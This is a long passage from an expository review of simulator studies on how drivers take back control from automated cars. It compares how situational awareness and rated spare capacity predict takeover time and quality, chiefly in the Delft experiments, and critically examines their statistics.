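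Training also changed what drivers did before the request. The practice group spent a smaller share of their time looking at the non-driving task than the first group did (23 percentage points less) and completed fewer tasks. They were therefore less absorbed when the request came, which could explain their faster reactions and lower workload. Lower workload tends to leave more spare capacity, which Liang and colleagues measured separately from awareness.

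Practice could also have improved lane-keeping by making drivers better at steering after a takeover. The paper concludes that the practice group kept to the lane better than both other groups, but only its advantage over the first group was statistically significant. Wang and colleagues interpret the practice group's lower workload and smaller rise in heart rate as signs of greater confidence, but they did not ask drivers how confident they felt, and the difference in heart rate was only 0.7 beats per minute.

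### Asking drivers to watch the road first

A car can also prompt drivers to watch the road before it is clear whether they will have to take over. Lu tested these monitoring requests in a simulator in Munich and analysed data from 38 drivers, who played Angry Birds or Candy Crush on a tablet while the car drove itself. Twelve seconds before each zebra crossing, the car said "Please monitor" but carried on driving. If pedestrians stepped out from behind an obstacle, it issued a takeover request five seconds before it would have hit them. On another drive, the same people received only the takeover requests.

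| Average result | With monitoring requests | Takeover requests only |
|---|---|---|
| Hands on the wheel | 0.38 s before the takeover request | 2.64 s after it |
| Time to brake after the takeover request | 1.86 s | 2.30 s |
| Minimum time to collision | 2.83 s | 2.56 s |
| Hardest braking | 8.42 m/s² | 8.72 m/s² |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 20.6 | 26.5 |

The difference in hardest braking could be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. Braking 0.44 seconds sooner is useful because, at a deceleration of 8 m/s², it takes another 13 km/h off the car's speed. With the monitoring requests, drivers also braked unnecessarily only once in 114 approaches to an empty crossing.

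Lu did not test what drivers knew about the traffic, so the experiment does not show that greater awareness made them brake sooner. When drivers received monitoring requests, they were already looking at the road in 61 of the 68 takeovers with usable eye-tracking data, compared with 15 of 67 without the requests. They also knew that something might be about to happen, and reported lower workload and more confidence in the system.

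During the extra seven seconds, drivers could see the crossing and expect someone to step out, but the pedestrians came into view only when the takeover request sounded. That expectation is a form of projection, so awareness may well have contributed. But drivers would also have had a head start just from putting down the tablet and looking up.

On a final drive, Lu gave drivers a monitoring request but no takeover request. Three of the 38 drivers hit the pedestrians even though their eyes were on the road and their hands were on the wheel. All three said afterwards that they had been relying on the takeover request. The other 35 braked an average of 2.37 seconds after the pedestrians appeared, up from 1.82 seconds the last time they had received both requests, although practice might have been expected to make them faster.

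The three drivers who crashed may have seen the pedestrians clearly. In Endsley's terms, they probably failed at comprehension, because they did not realise that they had to act without being told. All three could have scored full marks on a test that covered only what was on the road.

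## Spare capacity and confidence as predictors

Two drivers might know the same amount about the traffic when the car signals them to take over, but one might cope easily while the other is close to their limit. Researchers describe this as a difference in spare capacity, which is a driver's capability for a task minus the task's demand. The idea comes from a theory of everyday driving that the psychologist Ray Fuller set out in 2000 and developed over the following decade.

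### Fuller's theory

Fuller defines capability as what a driver can do at a given moment. It starts with physical traits such as reaction time, grows with training and experience, and shrinks when the driver is tired, drunk or upset. Demand comes from the road, the vehicle, other road users and the driver's own speed. The driver stays in control until demand exceeds capability, and after that avoids a crash only by luck or because somebody else gets out of the way.

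Drivers act to keep their capability above the demand, mainly by changing speed. They slow down in fog or when they feel tired, and speed up on an empty road. In Fuller's view, they aim for a level of difficulty they find acceptable, not necessarily the lowest possible.

A takeover leaves drivers much less choice. The car has set the speed, and the driver may still be thinking about something else when the demand suddenly rises. Drivers can reduce the demand by braking, which gives them more time. But the theory does not predict whether a driver with little spare capacity will take over sooner or later than others. Someone who feels overwhelmed might brake at once, or hesitate because there is too much to deal with.

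Spare capacity, like situational awareness, can become a circular explanation unless researchers measure capability and demand separately from the outcome.

### The Delft experiment

Most of the evidence on spare capacity in takeovers comes from the Delft simulator experiment, in which a crash blocked the lane seven seconds ahead. Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2024) reported the first results in *Examining the Role of Driver Perception in Takeover Time*. They expected drivers to take over later when demand was higher or capability lower, so they varied how hard the takeovers were.

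The nine takeovers combined three traffic densities (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three versions of the memory task. In the hardest version, drivers compared the blue box's position with its position two steps earlier, and in the middle version with its position one step earlier. The easiest version did not require them to remember a sequence.

The 57 drivers, 33 men and 24 women, were 18 to 81 years old, with an average age of 38.5. They first practised for ten minutes, or longer if they wanted. The researchers used 18 different orders for the nine combinations so that practice would affect each about equally.

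This balancing does not remove the effect of practice. By the ninth takeover, a driver had dealt with the same kind of crash eight times and had probably become faster and more confident. Confidence and speed could then correlate even if neither affected the other. Liang and colleagues later acknowledged that repetition might have influenced both.

The researchers timed the start of a takeover using the same steering and brake thresholds as Du and colleagues, but also counted pressing the accelerator, because some drivers might speed up to get ahead of a car in the left lane. Drivers rated each takeover immediately afterwards, so how it went could have influenced their ratings.

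### Eight ratings after every takeover

Drivers rated their agreement with eight statements, paraphrased in the table, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The last column shows how a driver might answer after a difficult takeover.

| Part | What the driver agrees or disagrees with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: anticipating | I foresaw what was about to happen | 4 |
| Capability: reacting | I was quick to respond to the request | 3 |
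| Capability: adjusting speed | I could control my speed well | 4 |
| Capability: changing lane | I could change lanes smoothly | 2 |
| Capability: staying safe | I could keep far enough from other cars | 2 |
| Demand: mental | The takeover took a lot of thought | 4 |
| Demand: visual | The takeover took a lot of looking | 3 |
| Demand: time pressure | I had little time left to take over | 5 |

Capability is the average of the first five answers and demand is the average of the other three. In the example, capability is 15/5 = 3 and demand is 12/3 = 4, so spare capacity is −1. The score can range from −4 to 4.

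Fuller's capability is what drivers can actually do, but these ratings record what drivers believed they could do when they started to take over. Rated capability is therefore close to confidence in one's own ability, which differs from trust, or confidence in the car. Liang and colleagues call rated capability "confidence" when they discuss drivers' satisfaction with their takeovers.

Two of the statements are close to being measures of takeover time itself. Drivers who agree that they responded quickly are estimating their own takeover time, and drivers who respond late have less time left. So some correlation between spare capacity and takeover time would be unsurprising even if Fuller's theory were wrong.

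Drivers also do not seem to judge capability and demand separately. Heavier traffic should raise demand without making drivers less skilled, but in the 2024 analysis, drivers in heavier traffic rated demand higher and their own capability lower. No driver rated both low. The eight answers may largely reflect a single judgement of how hard the takeover felt.

When Liang and colleagues later analysed ten outcomes of the same experiment, they combined these ratings with 12 eye-tracking measures, such as how soon and how often drivers checked the side mirrors. "Spare capacity" therefore covers more in that analysis than in the two that use only ratings.

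### How well the ratings predict takeover time

In *Predicting drivers’ takeover time for safe and comfortable vehicle control transitions*, Liang, Calvert and colleagues (2025) compared spare capacity with 13 driver characteristics. These were age, gender, mileage over the past year, days driven per week, self-rated driving skill, use of driver assistance, attitude to risk, trust in the automation, self-rated takeover skill, and how reckless, anxious, angry or patient the driver was during takeovers. The researchers left out years of driving experience because it was highly correlated with age.

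They started with 513 takeovers and kept 479. They excluded 16 because the driver took over before the request or forgot to press the button, and 18 from two drivers who did not complete the questionnaires. They built three models with CatBoost, a program that makes boosted decision trees much as XGBoost does.

| Information in the model | R squared | RMSE | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
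| 13 driver characteristics | 0.01 | 1.30 s | 1.00 s |
| Spare capacity | 0.13 | 1.22 s | 0.94 s |
| Both | 0.14 | 1.21 s | 0.94 s |

Spare capacity predicted takeover time better than all 13 characteristics together, and adding the characteristics did not significantly improve the prediction. Liang and colleagues conclude that it would be better for a car to monitor the driver's state than to collect a detailed profile.

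The researchers describe splitting the takeovers at random, so the model could have used the characteristics to identify individual drivers. This may have made the characteristics look more predictive than they are. They still explained only 1% of the variance, so either the same driver's takeover times vary a lot or the model made poor use of the characteristics.

Spare capacity improves predictions only a little in practice. The paper reports that R squared rose by more than 1,000% when spare capacity replaced the characteristics, but this is mainly because it started so close to zero. The average prediction error fell by 0.06 seconds, to 0.94 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels less than two metres in 0.06 seconds and 26 m in 0.94 seconds.

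None of the three models included traffic density or the version of the memory task. Heavy traffic could make a takeover feel harder and also make drivers slower to take over, in which case their ratings would predict takeover time partly because they reflected how busy the road was. The comparison shows that spare capacity is more informative than a driver's profile, but not that it adds anything to a count of the surrounding vehicles, which a car can make without asking the driver.

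### From a rating to a number of seconds

Liang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the average takeover time at each level of spare capacity:

takeover time = 3.01 − 0.33 × spare capacity

The driver in the example, with a spare capacity of −1, should take over after 3.01 + 0.33 = 3.34 seconds. The line gives the following times for other drivers:

| Spare capacity | Takeover time | Time left out of seven seconds |
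|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.33 s | 2.67 s |
| −2 | 3.67 s | 3.33 s |
| 0 | 3.01 s | 3.99 s |
| 2 | 2.35 s | 4.65 s |
| 4 | 1.69 s | 5.31 s |

Each extra point of spare capacity predicts a takeover a third of a second faster, or about 9 m of travel at 100 km/h. Drivers at opposite ends of the scale should differ by 2.64 seconds, or 73 m, which could easily determine whether they have room to brake.

But these are averages, and individual drivers' takeover times often differ widely from them. The model's RMSE of 1.22 seconds is as large as the predicted difference between two drivers whose spare capacity differs by almost four points. If the errors roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of drivers with a spare capacity of 0 will take over either before 1.8 seconds or after 4.2 seconds.

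The line may also understate the worst cases. In the 2024 analysis, Liang and colleagues sorted takeovers by both capability and demand. Drivers who gave the lowest capability ratings and the highest demand ratings took over after an average of 6.6 seconds, leaving them 0.4 seconds, or 11 m, before a crash. Few takeovers probably fell into this group, so the exact figure is unreliable, but low capability and high demand together might delay takeovers more than the straight line predicts.

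### Why the averages correlate so strongly

The averages that Liang and colleagues used for the line have a correlation of −0.98 with spare capacity, which is almost perfect. Liang and colleagues take this as evidence that spare capacity alone gives reliable predictions. For single takeovers, however, the correlation between the model's predictions and the actual times was only about 0.40. (It is positive because good predictions rise and fall with the actual times.)

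Both figures can be right, because averaging cancels out most of the differences between individual takeovers. Suppose the line is correct and single takeovers scatter around it with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds. Now sort the 479 takeovers into nine equal groups, one for each whole number from −4 to 4. Each group contains about 53 takeovers, so its average scatters by much less:

1.2 / √53 = 0.16 seconds

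The line itself makes the nine averages differ from each other, with a standard deviation of 0.85 seconds. The size of the correlation is the spread due to the line divided by the total spread:

0.85 / √(0.85² + 0.16²) = 0.98

For single takeovers, the scatter stays at 1.2 seconds. The ratings in the experiment had a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, a figure that follows from the prediction errors in the paper. The line therefore spreads the expected times by only 0.33 × 1.7 = 0.56 seconds, and the same calculation gives:

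0.56 / √(0.56² + 1.2²) = 0.42

A modest relationship across individual takeovers is therefore enough to produce an almost perfect one across the group averages. The real groups were probably not equal in size, but this makes little difference unless some were very small.

The correlation of 0.40 slightly overstates how well the model predicted takeover times. Its square is 0.16, but the model's R squared was 0.13. A correlation measures only whether predicted and actual times rise and fall together. Errors such as predicting every takeover half a second too early lower R squared but don't affect the correlation.

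The figure of −0.98 is useful for knowing how takeover times change on average as takeovers feel harder. The lower figures are the relevant ones for setting how much warning a car gives one driver, because that decision concerns a single takeover.

### Who reports having capacity to spare

Even if driver characteristics barely predict takeover time, they might still influence it by changing how demanding a takeover seems. Liang and colleagues investigated this with three more models, which predicted spare capacity instead of takeover time. The 13 characteristics explained 20% of its variance, traffic density and the memory task explained 18%, and together they explained 39%.

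Traffic density was the most important input, followed by the driver's anxiety during takeovers, trust in the automation, and the memory task. Anxious drivers reported less spare capacity and trusting drivers reported more. Liang and colleagues suggest that anxiety leads some drivers to overestimate the demand or underestimate their own ability, while trust does the opposite.

They infer that characteristics affect takeover time indirectly, through spare capacity. That is plausible, but they did not test for mediation, and the indirect effect would be small. If characteristics explain 20% of the variance in spare capacity, and spare capacity explains 13% of the variance in takeover time, characteristics can explain only about 3% of the variance in takeover time by this route (0.20 × 0.13).

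Some of the characteristics also overlap with the ratings they are used to predict. Drivers filled out the characteristics questionnaire after their ninth takeover, and one of its anxiety statements was about feeling nervous while taking over. Someone who has just found nine takeovers stressful will probably agree with that statement and will also have rated the takeovers as demanding, so the answer reflects the experiment as much as a stable trait.

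The evidence on traffic and the memory task is stronger, because the researchers chose which combination each driver faced. Both changed how much spare capacity drivers felt they had. But in the model, the hardest memory task lowered spare capacity by only about 0.2 points, and the easiest raised it by the same amount. On the fitted line, that 0.4-point difference corresponds to 0.13 seconds.

### Measuring load without relying on ratings

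Researchers can also infer spare capacity from how well drivers perform a task, because the more attention one task takes, the worse drivers should do at a second. Müller and colleagues (2021), cited by Liang and colleagues, used performance on a non-driving task as a sign of spare capacity. Drivers with more demanding tasks had less spare capacity and took longer to react.

This supports the Delft result without depending on how drivers felt about their own takeovers. Meteier's drivers took over later when counting backwards, although they were no less aware, which also fits the Delft result. In both experiments, though, the drivers might just have needed longer to stop what they were doing.

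Mental load may also affect how safely people drive after taking over. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested 37 drivers and found that it was an important predictor of takeover safety.

Stress should reduce a driver's capability even when the road stays the same. For the 2026 thesis *Acute stress and takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Liu tested 30 drivers under no, low and high stress on a simulated highway and simulated urban roads. Drivers under high stress kept to their lane less well on both types of road. On the highway they also drove more cautiously, which fits Fuller's idea that drivers reduce the demand when their capability falls. On urban roads, stress had no clear effect on anything except lane-keeping.

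Liu then trained models to detect stress from heart activity and skin conductance. The best one was right 88% of the time when tested on drivers whose data it had not seen. This is a harder test than a random split of takeovers, and closer to using the model in a car with a new owner. However, stress is only one of many things that could reduce a driver's capability.

### Confidence that exceeds ability

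The evidence that confidence predicts takeovers comes mainly from the Delft capability ratings. Drivers who rated their capability higher generally took over sooner. This may be because confidence helps people act without hesitating, because able drivers know they are able, or because drivers noticed they had reacted quickly and rated themselves accordingly. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

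The explanation matters because some drivers overestimate their abilities. SWOV (2010), the Dutch institute for road safety research, uses "calibration" to describe how road users adjust the difficulty of their task to what they think they can handle. People with a more accurate view of their own state and the risks around them are better calibrated. An overconfident driver might keep reading for an extra second after the takeover request because they expect to manage easily.

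SWOV describes two ways to measure how well people know their own capability. One is to ask them to compare themselves with others, such as the average driver. If far more than half say they are better than the typical driver, some must be wrong, but the comparison does not show which ones. The other is to ask people how many mistakes they expect to make in a test and then count the mistakes they make. This shows who overestimates themselves, so it is better suited to studying takeovers.

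The Delft correlations cannot show whether drivers are generally overconfident or underconfident, because adding one point to every driver's capability rating would not change the correlation with takeover time. A low correlation shows only that the ratings are a poor guide to which drivers take over faster.

Among the drivers who felt most capable in the 2024 analysis, takeover times did not fall steadily as the task became easier. Liang and colleagues suggest that confident drivers may put off taking control. According to the paper's abstract, drivers took considerably longer when they felt highly capable and found the demand low, but the results show only a slight rise in takeover time at the highest level of spare capacity. The large increase was among drivers who felt least capable and found the takeover most demanding.

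A slightly later takeover does not necessarily indicate overconfidence, since a capable driver might use the extra half-second to check the mirror. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to examine whether confident drivers who took over later also kept a safe distance and chose a free lane.

Other results suggest that some of the Delft drivers misjudged themselves. Very few described their driving skill as "inexperienced", although their mileage and driving frequency varied widely. In the analysis of ten outcomes, drivers who wanted more time to take over tended to drive less often and shorter distances, yet they rated their general driving skill highly. Liang and colleagues also found that drivers were more satisfied with their takeovers if they felt capable, were willing to take risks and spent less time looking at the side mirrors. Some of these drivers may have been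 skilled enough to need only a brief look, but a driver who fails to notice a car in the mirror can feel just as satisfied if the car doesn't get in the way.

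## What awareness adds once spare capacity is counted

A driver who knows a lot about the traffic may also feel that they have capacity to spare, so a measure of one can partly reflect the other. To find out what awareness adds, researchers need to put both measures into the same prediction model. In the most direct test so far, Liang and colleagues did this with 466 takeovers from the Delft simulator. For each of ten outcomes, they compared a model that used driver characteristics alone with three that added awareness, spare capacity or both.

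### What went into the models

The driver characteristics were the 13 that explained only 1% of the variance in takeover time in the companion analysis, plus years of driving experience. There were also 17 inputs for awareness and 20 for spare capacity.

| | Awareness | Spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings after each takeover | Understanding of the situation; attention available minus attention demanded; alertness before the request; ability to anticipate the steps needed to regain control | Five ratings of capability and three of demand |
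| When the eye tracker data come from | The 30 seconds before the request | From the request until the driver had changed lanes |
| Where the driver looked | Number of fixations on the road, the rear-view mirror, the side mirrors, the dashboard, and the takeover alert or button | For the road, the side mirrors, and the alert or button: time until the first look, number of fixations, total time and average length of a fixation |
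| How the eyes moved | Number of fixations and their longest, average and spread of durations; number of saccades and their highest, average and spread of speeds | Not used |

The first two awareness ratings come from SART, and the researchers based the other two on it. The 17 awareness inputs record how drivers felt and where they looked, but none tests knowledge the way SAGAT does, for example by checking whether a driver knew there was a car in the left lane.

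The eye measures also cover different periods, since those for awareness stop when the request sounds and those for capacity run through the takeover. A driver who takes over late has longer to glance at the mirrors before changing lanes, so some of the capacity inputs may result from a slow takeover. This would give capacity an advantage unrelated to the driver's state before the request.

One of the capacity inputs, the time until the driver first looks at the road, is also one of the outcomes. With that input included, the model could have predicted that outcome almost perfectly, but adding capacity reduced the error by only 1.2%. The researchers therefore presumably excluded the input when predicting that outcome, although they do not report doing so.

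As in the companion analysis, none of the models included traffic density or the version of the memory task, so some of spare capacity's apparent predictive power may be due to traffic density.

### The ten outcomes

The table gives each model's RMSE, so lower numbers mean better predictions. The fourth row is the rating of the time available, converted back into seconds.

| Outcome | Characteristics only | With awareness | With capacity | With both |
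|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button (s) | 0.685 | 0.622 | 0.666 | 0.613 |
| Time to look at the road (s) | 0.697 | 0.630 | 0.689 | 0.627 |
| Takeover time (s) | 1.308 | 1.235 | 1.154 | 1.125 |
| Rating of the time available (s) | 2.332 | 2.325 | 2.240 | 2.232 |
| Rating of risk (1 to 5) | 1.135 | 0.987 | 0.840 | 0.837 |
| Rating of satisfaction (1 to 5) | 1.044 | 0.874 | 0.656 | 0.659 |
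| Minimum time to collision (s) | 1.041 | 1.049 | 1.010 | 1.009 |
| Maximum steering angle (degrees) | 20.5 | 19.8 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Maximum acceleration (m/s²) | 1.623 | 1.611 | 1.396 | 1.408 |
| Maximum deceleration (m/s²) | 3.389 | 3.301 | 2.944 | 2.949 |

The last two columns show what awareness adds once spare capacity is counted. They are almost the same in most rows, and in four of them the model with both does slightly worse. Extra inputs can make a model less accurate on new cases because they give it more chance patterns to learn.

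Comparing four models in pairs gives six comparisons for each outcome, and each additional comparison raises the chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Liang and colleagues used the Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of comparisons. If they corrected for all six, a p-value of 0.02 became 0.12 and no longer counted as significant. The correction reduces false positives but makes small real improvements harder to detect, so a non-significant result in this study does not mean that awareness contributed nothing.

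### First reactions

Awareness clearly helped to predict how soon drivers pressed the takeover button. It reduced the prediction error by 9.2%, compared with a non-significant 2.8% for capacity. Adding awareness to the model with capacity reduced the error by a significant 7.9%, so awareness improved predictions beyond what capacity alone achieved. Capacity did not significantly improve a model that already included awareness.

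The results for the time drivers took to look at the road were similar. Awareness reduced the error by 9.7%, and capacity again made no significant difference.

These gains are small in practice. Awareness reduced the typical error by less than 0.07 seconds for each reaction. A car at 100 km/h travels less than two metres in that time.

The researchers calculated each input's importance, which is roughly its share of the model's total reduction in error. They included only inputs with a significant relation to the outcome. For the button press, the most important input was how alert drivers said they had been before the request, at 27%, followed by the number of times they had looked at the road, at 16%, and their spare attention, at 12%. Drivers pressed the button sooner when they were more alert, had more spare attention and had looked at the road more often.

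The number of earlier looks at the road accounted for 46% of the total importance in predicting how long drivers took to look at the road. This is almost inevitable, because a driver who keeps glancing up is more likely to be looking at the road already when the beeps sound. Looks at the dashboard came next at 12%, then spare attention at 11% and alertness at 9%.

Neither list includes the awareness ratings for how well drivers understood the situation or how well they could anticipate the steps needed to regain control. Of the 17 inputs, these two are the closest to comprehension and projection in Endsley's model. The predictors of first reactions were therefore alertness and attention to the road, and there is no sign that understanding the traffic contributed.

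This makes the result less surprising, even though Endsley's model suggests awareness should matter more for deliberate control than for first reactions. A driver who is alert and already glancing at the road will probably respond faster to a beep, whatever they know about the traffic. Drivers also rated their alertness after the takeover, so a quick reaction could have raised the rating.

### Takeover time

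Adding awareness to a model that contained only driver characteristics also improved its predictions of takeover time. Awareness reduced the prediction error by 5.6%, spare capacity by 11.8%, and the two together by 14.0%. All three reductions were significant.

Adding awareness to the model with capacity lowered the error from 1.154 to 1.125 seconds, a 2.5% reduction that was not statistically significant. Liang and colleagues conclude that the impact of awareness "becomes negligible" once capacity is included. That is fair in practical terms, since a car at 100 km/h covers only 0.8 m in the 0.029 seconds gained. But awareness reduced the error by 0.073 seconds when added to driver characteristics alone, so about two-fifths of that reduction remained with capacity included. The data are compatible with a small real contribution that 57 drivers were too few to confirm.

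Spare capacity did not make takeover time very predictable either. Even the model with every predictor included had a typical error of more than 1.1 seconds, or 31 m of travel.

All ten inputs in the researchers' final ranking for takeover time were measures of capacity. Three came from the drivers' ratings and together accounted for 53% of the importance: average capability (26%), spare capacity (16%) and average demand (11%). Spare capacity is capability minus demand, so the split in importance among the three is partly arbitrary.

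The other 47% came from eye movements after the request. Drivers who took over later also took longer to look at the side mirrors and at the alert or button, and they checked the mirrors more often. The researchers ranked only characteristics and capacity for this outcome, so the ranking does not show which awareness inputs came closest to mattering.

### Risk and satisfaction

Spare capacity reduced the error most for drivers' ratings of the takeover, by 26% for perceived risk and 37% for satisfaction. The reduction for satisfaction, equivalent to a 60% cut in squared error, was by far the largest improvement in the study.

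Awareness also predicted these ratings, reducing the error by 13% for risk and 16% for satisfaction. But it added almost nothing once the model included capacity. For risk, awareness reduced the error by 0.148 points when added to characteristics alone and by only 0.004 points when added to capacity. For satisfaction, adding awareness to capacity raised the error very slightly.

This is the clearest evidence in the study that the two sets of measures contain much of the same information. It is weaker evidence about what makes drivers feel safe, because the capability ratings nearly measure satisfaction itself. A driver who agrees that they reacted quickly, controlled their speed and changed lanes smoothly will usually also agree that they were satisfied with their takeover. Rated capability alone accounted for 55% of the importance for satisfaction.

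The three most important inputs for perceived risk were spare capacity (30%), capability (18%) and trust in the automation (7%). Drivers who felt less able to handle the takeover were more worried about an accident.

### Steering, acceleration and braking

Spare capacity significantly improved predictions of how abruptly people drove, reducing the error by 10% for the sharpest turn of the wheel, 14% for the strongest acceleration and 13% for the hardest braking. Drivers with less spare capacity generally had higher maximums on all three.

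Awareness did not significantly improve predictions of abruptness, with or without capacity in the model. Without capacity, its largest improvement was 3.4%, for steering. Unlike with risk and satisfaction, awareness had contributed little that capacity could replace.

Much of the success of the spare-capacity measures came from those that tracked drivers' use of the side mirrors. For steering, how long drivers looked at the mirrors in total and how often they looked made up 58% of the importance. For acceleration, four measures of mirror use made up 71%. Liang and colleagues treat late or frequent mirror checks as a sign that a driver has little spare capacity.

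The Delft researchers could also have counted mirror checks as a sign of awareness, since drivers check their mirrors to find out whether the next lane is free. Ding and colleagues, for example, looked for signs of awareness in drivers' gaze after the takeover request. If the Delft researchers had classified the mirror measures as awareness, they might have found that awareness predicted steering and acceleration better than capacity did.

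This objection applies less to braking. Spare capacity, rated capability and rated demand accounted for 59% of the importance in predicting it, and mirror use for only about 27%. But braking was hard to predict, and the best model was typically off by 2.9 m/s², most of the difference between not braking and braking firmly.

The steering errors have a different problem, which is that a few takeovers with extreme steering must have strongly influenced the result. The model with capacity had an RMSE of 18.5°, more than twice its average miss of 8.8°. If the errors followed a bell curve, the RMSE would be only about 1.25 times the average miss.

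### Where neither measure helped

Of the ten outcomes, only minimum time to collision directly measures how close the car came to crashing. Neither awareness nor capacity significantly improved predictions of it. Awareness slightly increased the prediction error, and capacity reduced it by 3%.

Liang and colleagues suggest that driver characteristics already contained the relevant information. The most important were distance driven in the past year, at 17%, and age, at 15%. Older drivers, less anxious drivers and those who trusted the automation tended to keep a larger margin. The account of inexperienced drivers is confusing, though, because it describes cautious drivers as having a shorter minimum time to collision and abrupt ones a longer one, even though a longer time means a wider margin of safety.

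Another possibility is that none of the measures predicted the margin well. The paper reports neither R squared nor the error of a model that always predicts the average, so readers cannot tell from the table whether characteristics predicted the margin well or hardly at all.

The other exception is how much more time drivers wanted. Adding capacity reduced the error by about 4% and adding awareness reduced it by 0.3%, neither significantly. Gender was the most important input at 18%, with men wanting more extra time than women. That comparison rests on 33 men and 24 women, however many takeovers each completed. Each driver may also use a sliding scale in their own consistent way, which a model could have learned if the same drivers appeared in both the training and test data.

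These two results limit the paper's general conclusion that spare capacity largely determines the quality of a takeover. Including capacity improved predictions for five of the seven quality measures, but not for the one closest to safety. "Determines" is also too strong, because the study measured how well inputs predicted outcomes and did not change any driver's capacity.

### Do other programs give the same result?

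Liang and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other programs, because a result can depend on the program that builds the model. A random forest builds many decision trees separately, each from a random selection of the data, and averages their predictions. Like XGBoost, LightGBM builds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, but it grows each tree differently.

Liang's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2026), which includes the study as a chapter, reports that the errors for these two programs come from ten-fold cross-validation repeated 100 times. Repetition makes the averages more stable, but the thesis does not specify whether all of a driver's takeovers were kept in the same fold.

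The paper reports how much each program's prediction error changed when awareness was added to a model that already included spare capacity. A minus sign means the error fell.

| Outcome | XGBoost | Random forest | LightGBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to press the takeover button | −7.9% | −6.6% | −11.3% |
| Time to look at the road | −8.9% | −8.4% | −10.7% |
| Takeover time | −2.5% | −0.9% | −4.8% |
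| Rating of the time available | −0.4% | +1.2% | +1.2% |
| Rating of risk | −0.4% | +1.4% | +0.3% |
| Rating of satisfaction | +0.4% | +0.3% | −1.0% |
| Minimum time to collision | −0.1% | +0.4% | +0.3% |
| Maximum steering angle | +1.0% | +0.1% | 0.0% |
| Maximum acceleration | +0.8% | −0.3% | +2.5% |
| Maximum deceleration | +0.2% | +0.3% | −1.7% |

In all three programs, awareness helps to predict the first two reactions but adds little or nothing for the seven measures of quality. For those measures, the error changes by between −1.7% and +2.5% when awareness is added, and two-thirds of the changes are increases. That range gives a rough idea of how much the error can change when awareness contributes nothing useful.

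Adding awareness to spare capacity cut LightGBM's error in predicting takeover time from 1.214 to 1.156 seconds. This was about twice XGBoost's improvement and larger than any of the changes for takeover quality. The random forest barely improved. Liang and colleagues report no significance test for LightGBM, so its improvement could be due to chance.

The LightGBM results also show no sign that awareness and capacity overlap for this outcome. Adding awareness reduced the model's error by 0.051 seconds when added to characteristics alone and by 0.058 seconds when added to capacity. If awareness and capacity carried the same information, the second reduction should have been much smaller than the first.

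The programs disagree as well about how far capacity outperforms awareness. When each was added separately to the driver characteristics, the errors for takeover time fell as follows:

| Program | With awareness | With capacity |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 5.6% | 11.8% |
| Random forest | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| LightGBM | 3.7% | 10.3% |

Capacity comes out ahead each time, but in the random forest the difference is only 0.04 seconds, or about a metre at motorway speed.

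The three programs' results differ most for how much more time drivers wanted. With driver characteristics alone, XGBoost's error was about 20% higher than that of the other two programs. Adding spare capacity then raised the random forest's error by 24%, from 1.94 to 2.40 seconds, while slightly lowering the errors of XGBoost and LightGBM. Liang and colleagues describe the patterns as consistent across all ten outcomes, but this outcome is an exception.

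Agreement between the programs is also a limited check, because all three were trained on the same 466 takeovers, ratings and eye movements. If drivers' ratings reflected how the takeover had just gone, that would have affected every program.

### The researchers' own reservations

Liang and colleagues list three limitations. People may drive differently on real roads than in a simulator. The analysis explores only superficially how the different inputs work together. The researchers also did not examine the correlation between awareness and spare capacity.

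The last of these matters most here. The paper attributes awareness's small contribution largely to its overlap with capacity, but the size of that overlap is unknown. The results for risk and satisfaction suggest that it is large. Those for braking and acceleration are not evidence either way, because awareness did not help with them in the first place. A table of correlations between the 17 awareness inputs and the 20 capacity inputs would have shown which ones overlap. Spare attention in SART, for instance, is a supply minus a demand, as spare capacity is.

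Liang adds further reservations in the thesis. A larger sample would be more representative, particularly if it included more people who consider themselves inexperienced drivers. The takeovers followed a fixed pattern and were not especially urgent, so the results may not apply to sudden emergencies. Drivers may also have adjusted to the task over nine similar takeovers. The researchers modified established questionnaires for use with takeovers, and the new versions may need further validation.

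### Is there a second test?

Two papers from Delft favour spare capacity, but they are not independent evidence because both use data from the same 513 takeovers by the same 57 drivers. Liang and colleagues analysed 479 of these in their study of takeover time, and the ten-outcome study used 466. The two sets differ only in which unusable cases the researchers removed. According to the thesis, one experiment supplied the data for both papers and for a third study on how much time to give drivers. In June 2026 the thesis still listed the ten-outcome study as under review at a journal.

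No other takeover experiment seems to have put measures of awareness and spare capacity into the same models and compared the errors. In the closest study, *Evaluating the impacts of situational awareness and mental stress on takeover performance*, Agrawal and Peeta tested signs of awareness and stress together on 134 drivers. Only the change in heart rate after the warning predicted performance, which fits the Delft results for takeover quality. Some of their awareness and stress measures were also correlated, so overlap is not limited to the Delft questionnaires.

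However, stress differs from spare capacity. Stress might reduce a driver's capability, but a calm driver can also lack capacity because the traffic is heavy or they have little experience. The experiment also measured awareness only through glances at the road before the warning. It therefore supports the view that such glances are a poor guide to takeover quality, but it does not show that a better measure of awareness would add nothing once capacity was measured.

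In Wang and colleagues' structural model, gaze was related to takeovers only through drivers' ratings of workload and trust. The Delft finding for risk is similar, in that awareness added almost nothing once drivers' ratings of their own capacity were counted. The comparison is limited because gaze is at best a partial measure of awareness.

Other experiments each support one half of the Delft result. Liang and colleagues cite Clark and colleagues (2017), who found that less aware drivers took longer to press a button to show that they wanted control back. They also cite Jia and colleagues (2024), who found that more aware drivers did not always take over sooner, especially in complex situations. More aware drivers also did not necessarily accelerate more gently, have a longer time to collision or deviate less on the road. These findings match the split between first reactions and later driving,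 but they concern only awareness, so they cannot show whether spare capacity would predict later driving better.

Azimi and colleagues discuss the Delft work on spare capacity and recorded much more about their drivers' mental state, including workload ratings, heart rate, skin conductance and frontal brain activity. They did not measure awareness, so their experiment cannot show whether it would have improved a prediction that already accounted for workload.

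## Possible reasons for the small added contribution

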